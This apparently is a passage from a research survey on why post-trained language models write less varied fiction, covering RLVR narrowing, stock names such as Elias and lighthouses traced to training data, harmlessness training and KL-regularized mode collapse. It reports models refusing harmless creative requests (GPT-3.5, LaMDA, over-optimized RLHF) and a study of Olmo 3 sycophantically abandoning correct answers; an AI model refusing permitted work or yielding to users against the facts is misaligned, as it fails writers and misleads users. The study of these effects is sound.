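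More surprisingly, the training also hardly changed scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model answered 56.0% correctly, the six RL-Zero checkpoints between 49.8% and 61.0%, and the finished Think model 93%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics should improve scores more than it did for the RL-Zero checkpoints, so the test prompts may have failed to bring out what those checkpoints had learned. Whatever the cause, the 93% average for retained diversity mostly reflects models that were still behaving like the base model.

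Where RL-Zero clearly changed the responses, there are signs of narrowing. The checkpoint trained longer on code solved 66.5% of the problems on a programming test at the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model. The distance among its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model, though the base model wrote few correct programs to compare. On general instructions, the checkpoint trained with the general reward beat the base model 76.7% of the time, and its SBERT distance was about half as large (0.155 against 0.319). But the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so some of the drop in distance may just reflect the loss of a few stray responses.

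RLVR after SFT and DPO is more relevant to the assistants people use. In Think, it slightly increased average diversity, mostly on summaries and code, but did not increase story diversity. In Instruct, it removed about a tenth of the story diversity that remained after DPO. The effect on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo stories was similarly modest.

### From solved problems to unsolved ones

Training on mathematics could in principle narrow the range of a model's fiction, because the model uses the same weights for both. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that this kind of narrowing spread from one mathematics problem to another.

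They used GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. For each problem, the model writes a group of n answers, and a program gives answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards equal the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards for that problem don't change the model. A KL penalty still applies, but it should preserve variety. So if training on each problem affected only that problem, the model would keep producing as many different answers as before to the problems it had never solved.

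Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and counted the different answers each gave during training. For comparison, they sampled the untrained versions the same number of times. The trained models gave fewer different answers to problems they had not yet solved. They solved new problems faster than the untrained models at first, but by the end they had solved fewer in the same number of attempts. The habits that training reinforced on solved problems had evidently spread to unsolved ones. For instance, a model that learns to begin every geometry problem with coordinates will do so even where that approach fails.

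*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model whose answers are all correct gets the maximum reward whether it always gives the same solution or spreads its probability over many. The reward therefore doesn't require narrowing, but nothing in it stops the narrowing once it begins.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most of the damage comes from continuing to train on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

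Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training, which suggests that p, its chance of success on each attempt, is about 1/8. Pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is then 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. More training on the problem can make success more reliable, but it can't noticeably increase pass@256. The training also keeps concentrating probability on the solutions that were already most likely.

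Chen and colleagues state the argument a little too strongly, because one success in eight attempts is weak evidence. A problem with a true p of 0.01 will produce a success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, and its Pass@256 is about 92%, which leaves some room to improve. But their experiments support the main point. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average Pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's.

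All of this evidence comes from mathematics. RL-Zero is the only direct test of whether the narrowing reaches fiction. Its two mathematics checkpoints had story distances of 0.543 and 0.546, slightly above the base model's 0.540. That is mildly reassuring, but those checkpoints also showed little sign of their training on arithmetic. The overtraining argument may apply more directly when developers use reinforcement learning on stories themselves and score them with a reward model. Once nearly every story earns a high score, further training can do little to improve quality but could still make the stories more alike.

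### Reasoning models and human readers

A language model judged the comparisons behind the 97% win rates, which leaves open whether human readers would agree. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human readers on stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model and one by a non-reasoning model from the same developer, both written from the same premise.

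| | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the AI judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |

None of the readers' preferences differed significantly from an even split, and two readers agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time. The AI judge, which the researchers had tuned to match human ratings of older stories, chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs.

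The DeepSeek comparison isolates the effect of training for reasoning better, because both models come from the same base model. It suggests that this training did little for the quality of the stories, though the models also differ in other ways. The judge's near-unanimity is also a reason not to take the 97% win rates literally, although those came from a different judge, and the gap between a base model and an assistant is much wider than the gap between two finished assistants. West and Potts's readers also liked the base model's poems least. The post-trained stories are therefore probably better, but human readers might well have preferred them by a smaller margin.

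The students rated the stories' quality, not how much they differed, but one pair that the researchers reproduce illustrates how similar a reasoning model's story can be to its counterpart's. In the premise, a minor god wants to reward a girl for visiting a humble shrine every year until old age. In both stories, the girl arrives with a scraped knee, and when she dies, the god rewards her by making her spirit a child again.

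## Tracing stock characters and settings to the training data

Chatbots asked for a story with no other instructions often write about a lighthouse keeper, often named Elias. The software engineer Daniel May noticed this early in 2026. 404 Media reported that May got similar stories about lighthouses, clockmakers and explorers from Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini.

Embedding distances can show that stories have become more alike, but not where the similarities came from. Names and settings are easier to trace because anyone with access to the training data can count how often they appear in it.

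### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. They ran five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each on every model. Another language model then listed the first names, settings and professions in each story.

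Hamilton and Mimno kept the 663 words that at least two of the four models used. To find the dominant ones, they measured how many stories the most common words cover and used a changepoint analysis to look for where that curve changes abruptly. This gave eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, and 56% of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

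Hamilton and Mimno compared these stories with 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021, and with the parts of Olmo 3's training data that a classifier labelled as fiction. These are the rates per million words for six of the eleven:

| | All four models | Olmo 3 Think only | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
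| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| mayor | 198 | 272 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Words chosen for being common in one collection will usually be less common in others, but that can't explain a 900-fold difference for Elias. Amateur fiction doesn't explain such differences either, since Elara appears in three of 272,600 human stories from WritingPrompts.

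Hamilton and Mimno compare Olmo's training data with the combined output of all four models, but this hides large differences between the models. GPT-5.4-Mini wrote nearly all the characters named Mara, Gemini most of those named Elias, and Olmo nearly all of those named Elara. Olmo's training data can directly explain only Olmo's stories, so the second column is the relevant comparison.

The names seem to come from post-training. Olmo uses Elara most, then Elias, then Mara, which is their order in the post-training fiction and the reverse of their order in the pretraining fiction. The match is suggestive, though it rests on only three names. The lighthouse is harder to explain, because "mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training fiction, yet Olmo's stories use "lighthouse" seven times as often.

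### Is the preference data responsible?

Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data as the source, and suggest that all current models have probably trained on the same data. Their main evidence is how the share of stories containing any of the eleven words changes from stage to stage:

| Training data | Stories | Stories with any of the words | Share | Portion of all such stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
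| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% | 70% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% | 18% |
| RL | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% | 12% |

The share rises at each stage, but most of these stories are in the SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues increased this imbalance by going through the SFT data twice and the preference data once, so Olmo 3 trained on nearly eight times as many such stories during SFT as during DPO.

Some of these words have nothing to do with Elias, since a baker or a mayor can turn up in any story. At most 1.4% of the human WritingPrompts stories contain one of them, based on the sum of the counts for each word. The share is about twice that in the SFT data and nearly six times that in the DPO data, so the preference data stands out.

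The RL figure is the least informative of the three. Judging by the counts for each source, nearly all the RL stories come from two datasets. A dataset of prompts with several checkable constraints supplies about 337 of the 370 stories. In the other, a general chat mix, the share is only 1.9%, lower than in the SFT data.

RL also scores the model's own responses, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the stories in the dataset. For the prompts with constraints, Ettinger and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the response met every constraint and 0 otherwise, so including a lighthouse did not by itself increase the reward.

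The DPO figure has a different problem, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted response in each pair, while DPO trains on the contrast between the accepted and rejected responses. If lighthouses were in 8% of the accepted stories and 12% of the rejected ones, training could make them *less* likely. For the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to write the accepted responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. No human rater chose between them, so raters' taste for typical stories can't have directly influenced this step. We would need to know whether the larger Qwen model writes about lighthouses more often than the smaller one, and the published counts don't show this.

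### What a causal test looks like

Counting examples in accepted responses can be misleading, as a study of a different trait shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined why Olmo 3 Instruct abandons correct answers when a user objects. The model did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

The preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for a reasonable update. The accepted responses were no more agreeable overall than the rejected ones. Someone searching for such examples would have concluded that the data was harmless.

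Blank and colleagues then retrained the DPO stage on altered data. With Qwen3-32B writing the accepted responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, they could predict much of the variation in the student from:

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the teachers behind the accepted and rejected responses give in to users. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, according to the model's internal activations, didn't reduce the behaviour. The signal was apparently spread thinly across the whole dataset.

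If lighthouses work the same way, deleting the 548 accepted stories might change very little. The comparison is limited, since a character's name may depend more on explicit examples than a tendency to back down does. But it shows why the counts alone can't establish the cause. Nobody has retrained Olmo without the lighthouse stories or with different teachers to see whether Elias disappears.

Hamilton and Mimno generated stories only from the finished Think model, so their results don't show whether the SFT checkpoint already wrote about lighthouses. Testing this would be cheap, since their 20,000 stories cost $180 and the earlier checkpoints are public. In the embedding comparison of the same line of checkpoints, most of the loss of story diversity came at SFT, which makes the SFT data at least as plausible a source as the preference data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate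 the evidence when they describe the lighthouse study as an end-to-end attribution to the source documents.

### How 4% of the stories could set the default

Only about 4% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno give the total as 3,053 of 78,958, although their counts by stage add up to 3,010. It seems strange that so few stories could have so much influence.

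Part of the answer may be that 78,958 is too high. On a test with equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, the classifier's precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.98, so it labelled about a third of the non-fiction as fiction. Hamilton and Mimno found 59,276 stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but the Think model's SFT data has only 83,054 WildChat prompts, and it's unlikely that 71% of them asked for fiction. Either the total pools several Olmo 3 datasets, or many of the "stories" are ordinary chat.

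The more important reason is probably that most of the real stories answer much more specific requests. Hamilton and Mimno found a great deal of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Ettinger and colleagues found the same when preparing chat data for RL. In a draft of 57,819 examples, the video game characters Natsuki and Monika each appeared more than 1,200 times, so they limited every character to at most ten appearances.

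Training on a story about Natsuki teaches the model what to write when a user asks for Natsuki, but little about what to call the hero when the user names nobody. If, hypothetically, only 4,000 of the training stories answered open requests and 1,500 of those contained one of the eleven words, the share would be 37.5% for open requests, even though it is 4% overall. The lighthouse stories do cluster among generic fiction, which is consistent with the words being more common in responses to open requests. A next step would be to sort the training stories by how much their prompts specify.

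Even 37.5% is far below 88.3%, so something must also amplify the common choices. Elara appears about twice as often as Elias in the post-training fiction but seven times as often in Olmo's stories. Elias appears 2.4 times as often as Mara in that fiction but more than ten times as often in Olmo's stories.

An experiment on finished models suggests that this concentration doesn't depend on particular names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. The top name's average share of characters fell from 21% to 8%, but new names began to recur. Gemma 3, which had favoured Tiber, used Hemlock 44 times in about 200 stories, and Ministral 3 switched from Elias to Veyra. Training data may therefore explain why a model uses Elias most often, but not why it uses any one name so often.

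### The conjecture about safe stories

Many of the post-training stories contain crude humour, adult content or copyrighted characters, which Olmo 3 seldom writes unprompted. Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that training makes models more likely to write stories like the safest ones they learn from. The kindly lighthouse keeper, a very safe character, fits this conjecture, which they leave for future work.

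WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, has the highest share of stories with any of the eleven words, at 22.8%. That seems to support a link to safety data, but it is only 23 stories out of 101, and less than 1% of all such stories in the post-training data. The prompts with checkable constraints, which have nothing to do with safety, reach 20.4% with sixteen times as many stories.

The teacher model probably doesn't explain the WildGuardMix result. Ettinger and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses for chat, safety and multilingual prompts, yet the share is 2.6% in the WildChat stories and 1.8% in the multilingual set. So the prompts seem to matter. R1 may have used harmless stock material when a request was risky, or the safety prompts may have specified less of the story. Experiments that vary the safety training are a better test than these 23 stories.

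### Different families, different names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared names across 20 models, with about 200 stories from each under ordinary prompting. The stories were in four languages and had to include five given pictograms in order. For a model whose stories have N named characters, with name i used cᵢ times, they calculated the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

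Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The results for six of the models, when they received the pictograms as text, show how much the families differ:

| Model | Three most frequent names | Chance of a shared name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias, Elara, Elian | 18.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara, Leo, Barnaby | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber, Elara, Elias | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira, Mara, Lina | 3.8% |
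| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Leo, Elara, Elias | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias, Liora, Lena | 3.2% |

Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, but their most common names differ. The top name can also depend on the language. Gemma's is Tiber only in English, while Gemini's is Elias in all four languages. Turning on reasoning didn't make names more varied in any of the four model families that allowed a comparison.

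The names a model uses most often also depend on the kind of character. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models for fictional scientists and other experts, using 30 prompts per condition. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. When asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Vasquez with a character named Marcus Chen 23% of the time.

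With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the name Vasquez fell to 6% of the single-expert responses (two out of 30). Brzozowski and Chung take this decline as evidence that Anthropic suppressed the name. They may be right, but a change in training data could have had the same effect without anyone noticing the name.

Their work began with a name that could be traced more directly to training data. While studying models fine-tuned on text written by Claude Sonnet, Brzozowski and other colleagues kept finding a Dr. Elena Rodriguez in five unrelated subject areas. Rodriguez had been Claude's default name for an expert before Vasquez, and the other models had learned it from the synthetic text.

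Olmo may have picked up the name Elara from Qwen. Qwen models wrote many of Olmo's SFT responses and both the preferred and rejected responses in its Think preference pairs, and Elara is the most common character name for both Olmo 3 Think and Qwen 3.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Qwen models in the name study are newer than those that generated Olmo's training responses. If Elara did come from Qwen, finding the name's origin would require Qwen's training data, which its developers haven't released.

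## What harmlessness training does to fiction

Hamilton and Mimno's conjecture about safe stories is one version of a common complaint, that developers make a model's fiction bland when they train it to be harmless. The complaint mixes three effects. The model may refuse a subject, such as a sex scene. It may accept the subject but soften it, for example by making the villain repent and ending with a moral. The stories it writes may also become more alike. Writers have reported refusals and softening in finished products since 2022. The evidence that harmlessness training reduces variety is much weaker, because hardly anyone has tested this by changing only the safety data.

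### Happier stories can be just as varied

Suppose a model writes 100 stories and readers sort the endings into happy and sad. If p is the share of each kind, the effective number of endings is 1/Σp². It equals 1 when every ending is of the same kind and 2 when the two kinds are equally common. Here are three ways that training could make the endings happier:

| Happy endings before | Happy endings after | Effective number before | Effective number after |
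|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 95% | 2.00 | 1.10 |

The variety of endings rises in the first case, stays the same in the second and falls in the third. In all three, plots and characters could be as varied as before.

*Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to story plans. Models were given a list of 200 story elements, such as events and character types, and repeatedly asked to choose 20 for a story. GPT-5 chose with nearly the same diversity whether it was told to be a hopeful writer or a cynical one, but it favoured very different elements. The study changed the model's instructions rather than its training, but it shows that tone can change greatly with little change in variety.

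Refusals can distort the usual diversity scores. Suppose sixteen stories have an average distance of 0.5 between them. If eight are replaced with identical refusals, each at a distance of 0.8 from every remaining story, the average rises to 0.54, although the model now writes half as many stories. A study of harmlessness training therefore has to count refusals separately and score only the stories.

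### Writers who wanted meaner characters

The first detailed complaints appear in *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022). The Google project commissioned 13 published writers to spend eight weeks with Wordcraft, a text editor built on Google's LaMDA model. Google had fine-tuned LaMDA on conversations that annotators had labelled safe and sensible. The poet Michelle Taransky found that it "seemed very reluctant to generate people doing mean things". The short-story writer Ken Liu said that good writing is transgressive and that a good writing partner should be too. When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas tried to write a lesbian romance, Wordcraft kept suggesting that she add a male character or have the two women talk about friendship.

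Ippolito and colleagues see a conflict between a safe chatbot and a useful writing partner. That seems right but incomplete, because Google trained LaMDA to be sensible as well as safe, and some of the complaints are about the sensible part. The poet Joseph Mosconi, for instance, wanted metaphors that were "not quite sensible". The trouble with the romance may have come from web text, since Ippolito and colleagues suggest that clichés were most common where the model had seen few similar stories. Their prompts also affected the results. Several of Wordcraft's built-in examples featured someone named Sarah, and the tool then suggested a Sarah for every participant's story.

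In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) had 17 emerging writers, all formally trained in creative writing, produce 30 stories with GPT-3.5. The model refused some requests outright. It would not describe a sex scene between two characters. Asked to describe the apartment of a "man-hating feminist lesbian artist", it declined to stereotype anyone and described a bohemian room with colourful tapestries.

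GPT-3.5 also softened the stories it did write. In one, an alligator that had just attacked a woman had a look of sadness in its eyes, and the writer had to ask for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". Another writer rejected an uplifting ending and asked for a cynical one. A third complained that every story ended with a moral. One participant said the model seemed to write the same story over and over, even from very different prompts.

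Post-training almost certainly taught GPT-3.5 to refuse, since a base model has little reason to break off a story and say that it is an AI with professional standards. The moral endings are harder to explain. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect the safety training, but neither group of writers had a version of the model without it, and there could be other causes. One participant thought that GPT-3.5 wrote fiction like an essay, "with a clear development and conclusion". If most of the responses in its SFT data were explanations, it may have learned to end a story the way it ends an explanation.

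### One plot for 236 countries

The largest collection of softened stories comes from *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025). Rettberg and Wigers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to "Write a 1500 word potential American story", and repeated the prompt with other nationalities to cover 236 countries. They included the word "potential" because the model otherwise tended to summarize existing novels. They generated 50 stories per country and 50 with no nationality, 11,850 in all. They counted words across the whole collection, ran an emotion classifier on short summaries, and closely read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories, along with samples from many other countries.

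Most of the stories the researchers read have the same plot. Someone lives in a small town or returns to it, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and revives them by organizing a festival or something similar. The details vary between countries but differ little within each one. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that start with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines".

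Serious conflict mostly stays in the background or ends too easily. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, protests spread to cities abroad, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home. In some of the Israeli stories, the threat is a developer who wants to build a resort on an olive grove.

So GPT-4o-mini's stories are both soft and alike. The study can't show which stage made them so, since it has no base model or earlier checkpoint for comparison. Rettberg and Wigers think the blandness probably comes partly from deliberate alignment and filtering and partly from the model averaging over its training text. Developers also filter violent pages out of pretraining data, which could soften fiction before post-training begins. (The paper describes GPT-4o-mini as one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models, which it isn't, so the refusal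 scores it cites probably belong to a different model.)

The plot has an obvious human source. Rettberg and Wigers point to the Hallmark channel's sentimental television films. In 40% of the 424 films that the *New York Times* analysed, the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up. But Hallmark films are romances, and the GPT-4o-mini stories contain almost no romance. A model that was only imitating pleasant films would presumably have kept the love story, while training against sexual content might have removed it. This is weak evidence that harmlessness training shaped the stories, though a request for a "Norwegian story" may simply be more likely to produce a story about heritage than one about love.

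### Villains who lose their temper

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction that safety training makes models bad at playing villains. They had models act out 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, each in a given scene. A language model deducted points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

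Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes deceit more heavily than aggression, so a model writes a villain as angry when the character ought to be lying. In a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits.

This is plausible, but Yi and colleagues didn't compare any model with and without safety training, and some of their results don't fit. They point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, ranked only 10th and 16th of 18 on villains. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below both, and they don't claim that those two had especially strict safety training. The average deduction among villains was also larger for loyalty (3.74) than for cruelty (3.33), though no developer trains against loyalty.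 Perhaps schemers are just difficult to write, since the author has to keep track of what a character wants, what the character says and what everyone else believes.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), often cited as evidence that making models safer reduces their creativity, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine. The chat model's customers were nearly all women, were all between 28 and 35, and came from three countries. Its reviews were almost all close to +1 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, while the base model's ranged from −0.75 to +0.97.

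Here the tone became more positive and the variety fell at the same time. The size of the tone shift is uncertain because the chat model's reviews averaged 457 characters and the base model's 109. The sentiment score adds up the positive and negative words in a text, so a long cheerful review scores closer to +1 than a short one. In the test closest to fiction, the models continued the sentence "Steve is the CEO of a startup company". The average entropy over the five most likely next tokens was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model.

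Meta did much more than debias the chat model, although the paper's subtitle calls the loss "the price of debiasing". Meta used SFT and then RLHF with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The comparison can't show how much of the loss came from each. Coffee machines and startups are also not subjects that would be expected to affect a safety reward model's scores.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, came a little closer to a fair test by starting from an SFT model with no dedicated safety data. They trained it with several preference optimization methods, including DPO and RLHF, on a mix of 9,686 general examples and 10,796 safety examples. All but one method lowered embedding diversity. But they didn't train a version on the general examples alone, and general preference data can lower diversity on its own, so the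 safety examples may not have caused the drop. Their test prompts were also instructions and summaries, not stories.

Two of their side observations are useful for planning a better test. The model began to refuse many harmless requests when RLHF moved it too far from its starting point, so refusals depend on the strength of the optimization as well as on the data. RLHF had also made responses longer in an earlier model trained on the general data, but adding safety examples seems to have prevented this. Safety data can therefore change diversity scores just by changing response length.

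### Training against toxicity alone

The closest thing to a safety-only test on story prompts used GPT-2, which has no assistant training at all. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained it with a single reward, a score from Google's Perspective service for how rude or disrespectful a text is. Their method, Quark, has the model generate text, sorts the results into five groups by reward, and trains the model to associate each group with a label. At test time, the model gets the label for the best group. They compared it with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, on the same reward. These are the results for prompts from WritingPrompts, which neither method had trained on:

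| | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a toxic text among 25 continuations | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Distinct word pairs | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Distinct word triples | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Nearly all the toxicity disappeared, but the wording stayed varied. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used passages from the web and rewarded positive sentiment instead. The share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50% to 95%. When they rewarded negative sentiment, it fell to under 3%. The proportion of distinct word pairs dropped slightly, to 0.80, in both cases, so the small loss of variety doesn't seem to have come from positive sentiment itself.

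These results are encouraging, but they only concern wording. In Olmo 3, distinct n-grams also rose even as its stories converged on the same content. Rudeness is also a narrow target, since a model can avoid insults and still write about murder. Modern harmlessness training, by contrast, covers whole subjects.

### Other routes to a happy ending

Researchers have found the same positivity in many finished models. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reports that characters in AI-written stories have much more positive relationships than characters in human-written ones. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that AI stories are uniformly positive and low in emotional intensity. Harmlessness training could produce this pattern,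 but so could ordinary SFT data and raters' tastes.

*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) points out that stories that resolve conflict through insight or personal change are common throughout human writing, not only in fiction. This can't fully explain why models favor such stories, because base models learn from the same writing, and post-training reduced the share of conflict in Li and colleagues' comparison. SFT could strengthen the habit if its example stories are short and tidy, even if the data contains no refusals.

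Raters' tastes could have the same effect. In West and Potts's study, readers tended to prefer the more pleasant poems. AI judges may reward tidiness even more. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension by generating 100 possible endings after each sentence of a story and checking how much they differ. Stories by leading models had less tension than any other collection tested, because their outcomes became predictable too early, yet AI judges with scoring rubrics rated them above professional fiction. A developer who used such judges to build preference data would reward early resolution even after removing every safety example.

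Harmlessness training should most affect how models write about sex, violence and deceit, while a taste for the pleasant should make all their fiction more pleasant. One of Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers rejected an uplifting ending about four friends putting on an art exhibition. The ending contained nothing dangerous to avoid, so SFT data or raters' tastes seem more likely to have caused it. Either account could explain the sad alligator.

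### The experiment that would settle it

No one seems to have published a comparison of stories or poems from models that differ only in whether they were trained on safety examples. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar experiment, run for another purpose. Its two models had the same architecture, pretraining, other post-training data and amount of safety training, but different methods of safety training. Because both models had safety training, comparing them can't show what fiction would be like without it, but keeping everything else the same is the right design for finding out.

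An easy first test would use reward models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness only, for harmlessness only and for both. The helpful-only models were better at recognizing when a request that might look risky deserved an answer. Researchers could have one SFT model write fifty stories per prompt, then score the stories with each reward model. If the harmless-only model's top-scoring stories were happier or more similar to each other than the helpful-only model's, that would be direct evidence about the effect of the harmlessness objective. Anthropic's public preference data would suit this test because its helpful and harmless parts came from separate tasks. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), raters for the harmless part only had to pick the more harmful of two responses, with no definition of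 harm and no regard for quality, so a story's dullness would not have counted against it.

The full experiment would retrain Olmo 3 in four versions:

| | Safety examples in preference data | None in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety examples in SFT data** | the usual recipe | tests preference data |
| **None in SFT data** | tests SFT data | no safety examples at all |

Ordinary examples would replace the ones removed, so every version gets the same amount of training. Each version would need several runs. The prompts should include harmless subjects as well as dark ones, and the researchers should report separately on refusals, tone and the variety of the remaining stories.

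Even then, finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because the models that wrote most of Olmo 3's ordinary training responses had been through harmlessness training themselves. If their stories were already soft, Olmo would learn to write soft stories without any safety examples. To rule this out, the ordinary stories in the training data would have to come from people or from a model trained only to be helpful.

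## Explanation one: optimization concentrates probability

The training objective itself may explain why a model that could write many acceptable stories settles on a few. In RLHF, the model that scores best on the objective can put nearly all its probability on a handful of texts, even if raters only slightly prefer them. Stock names and safety examples may influence which stories the model writes, but they don't explain this narrowing.

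### The model that RLHF aims for

Let π_ref(y) be the probability of a text y before RLHF, R(y) its reward, and β the weight of the KL penalty. RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

To solve this, define a distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective leaves:

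J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible model. Its probability for each text is the old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a model can write ten stories, all equally likely, and one of them scores 0.2 higher than the rest. If β is 0.05, the weight Kirk and colleagues used for their summaries, the better story's probability is multiplied by exp(0.2/0.05) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6 relative to the others. Its share becomes 54.6/(54.6 + 9), or about 86%. The effective number of stories, calculated as for the Vendi score, falls from 10 to about 2. Other values of β give:

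| β | Share of the better story | Effective number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 99.999998% | 1.0 |

A gap of 0.2 is small. Developers usually fit a reward model so that people prefer the higher-scoring of two texts with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0.2, people prefer the better story 55% of the time. But in the optimal model at β = 0.05, that story is 55 times as likely as each of its rivals.

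### Two ways to end up with one story

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that collapse is what this objective asks for, even with perfect training and unlimited computing power. They compare two texts under the optimal model, which makes Z cancel:

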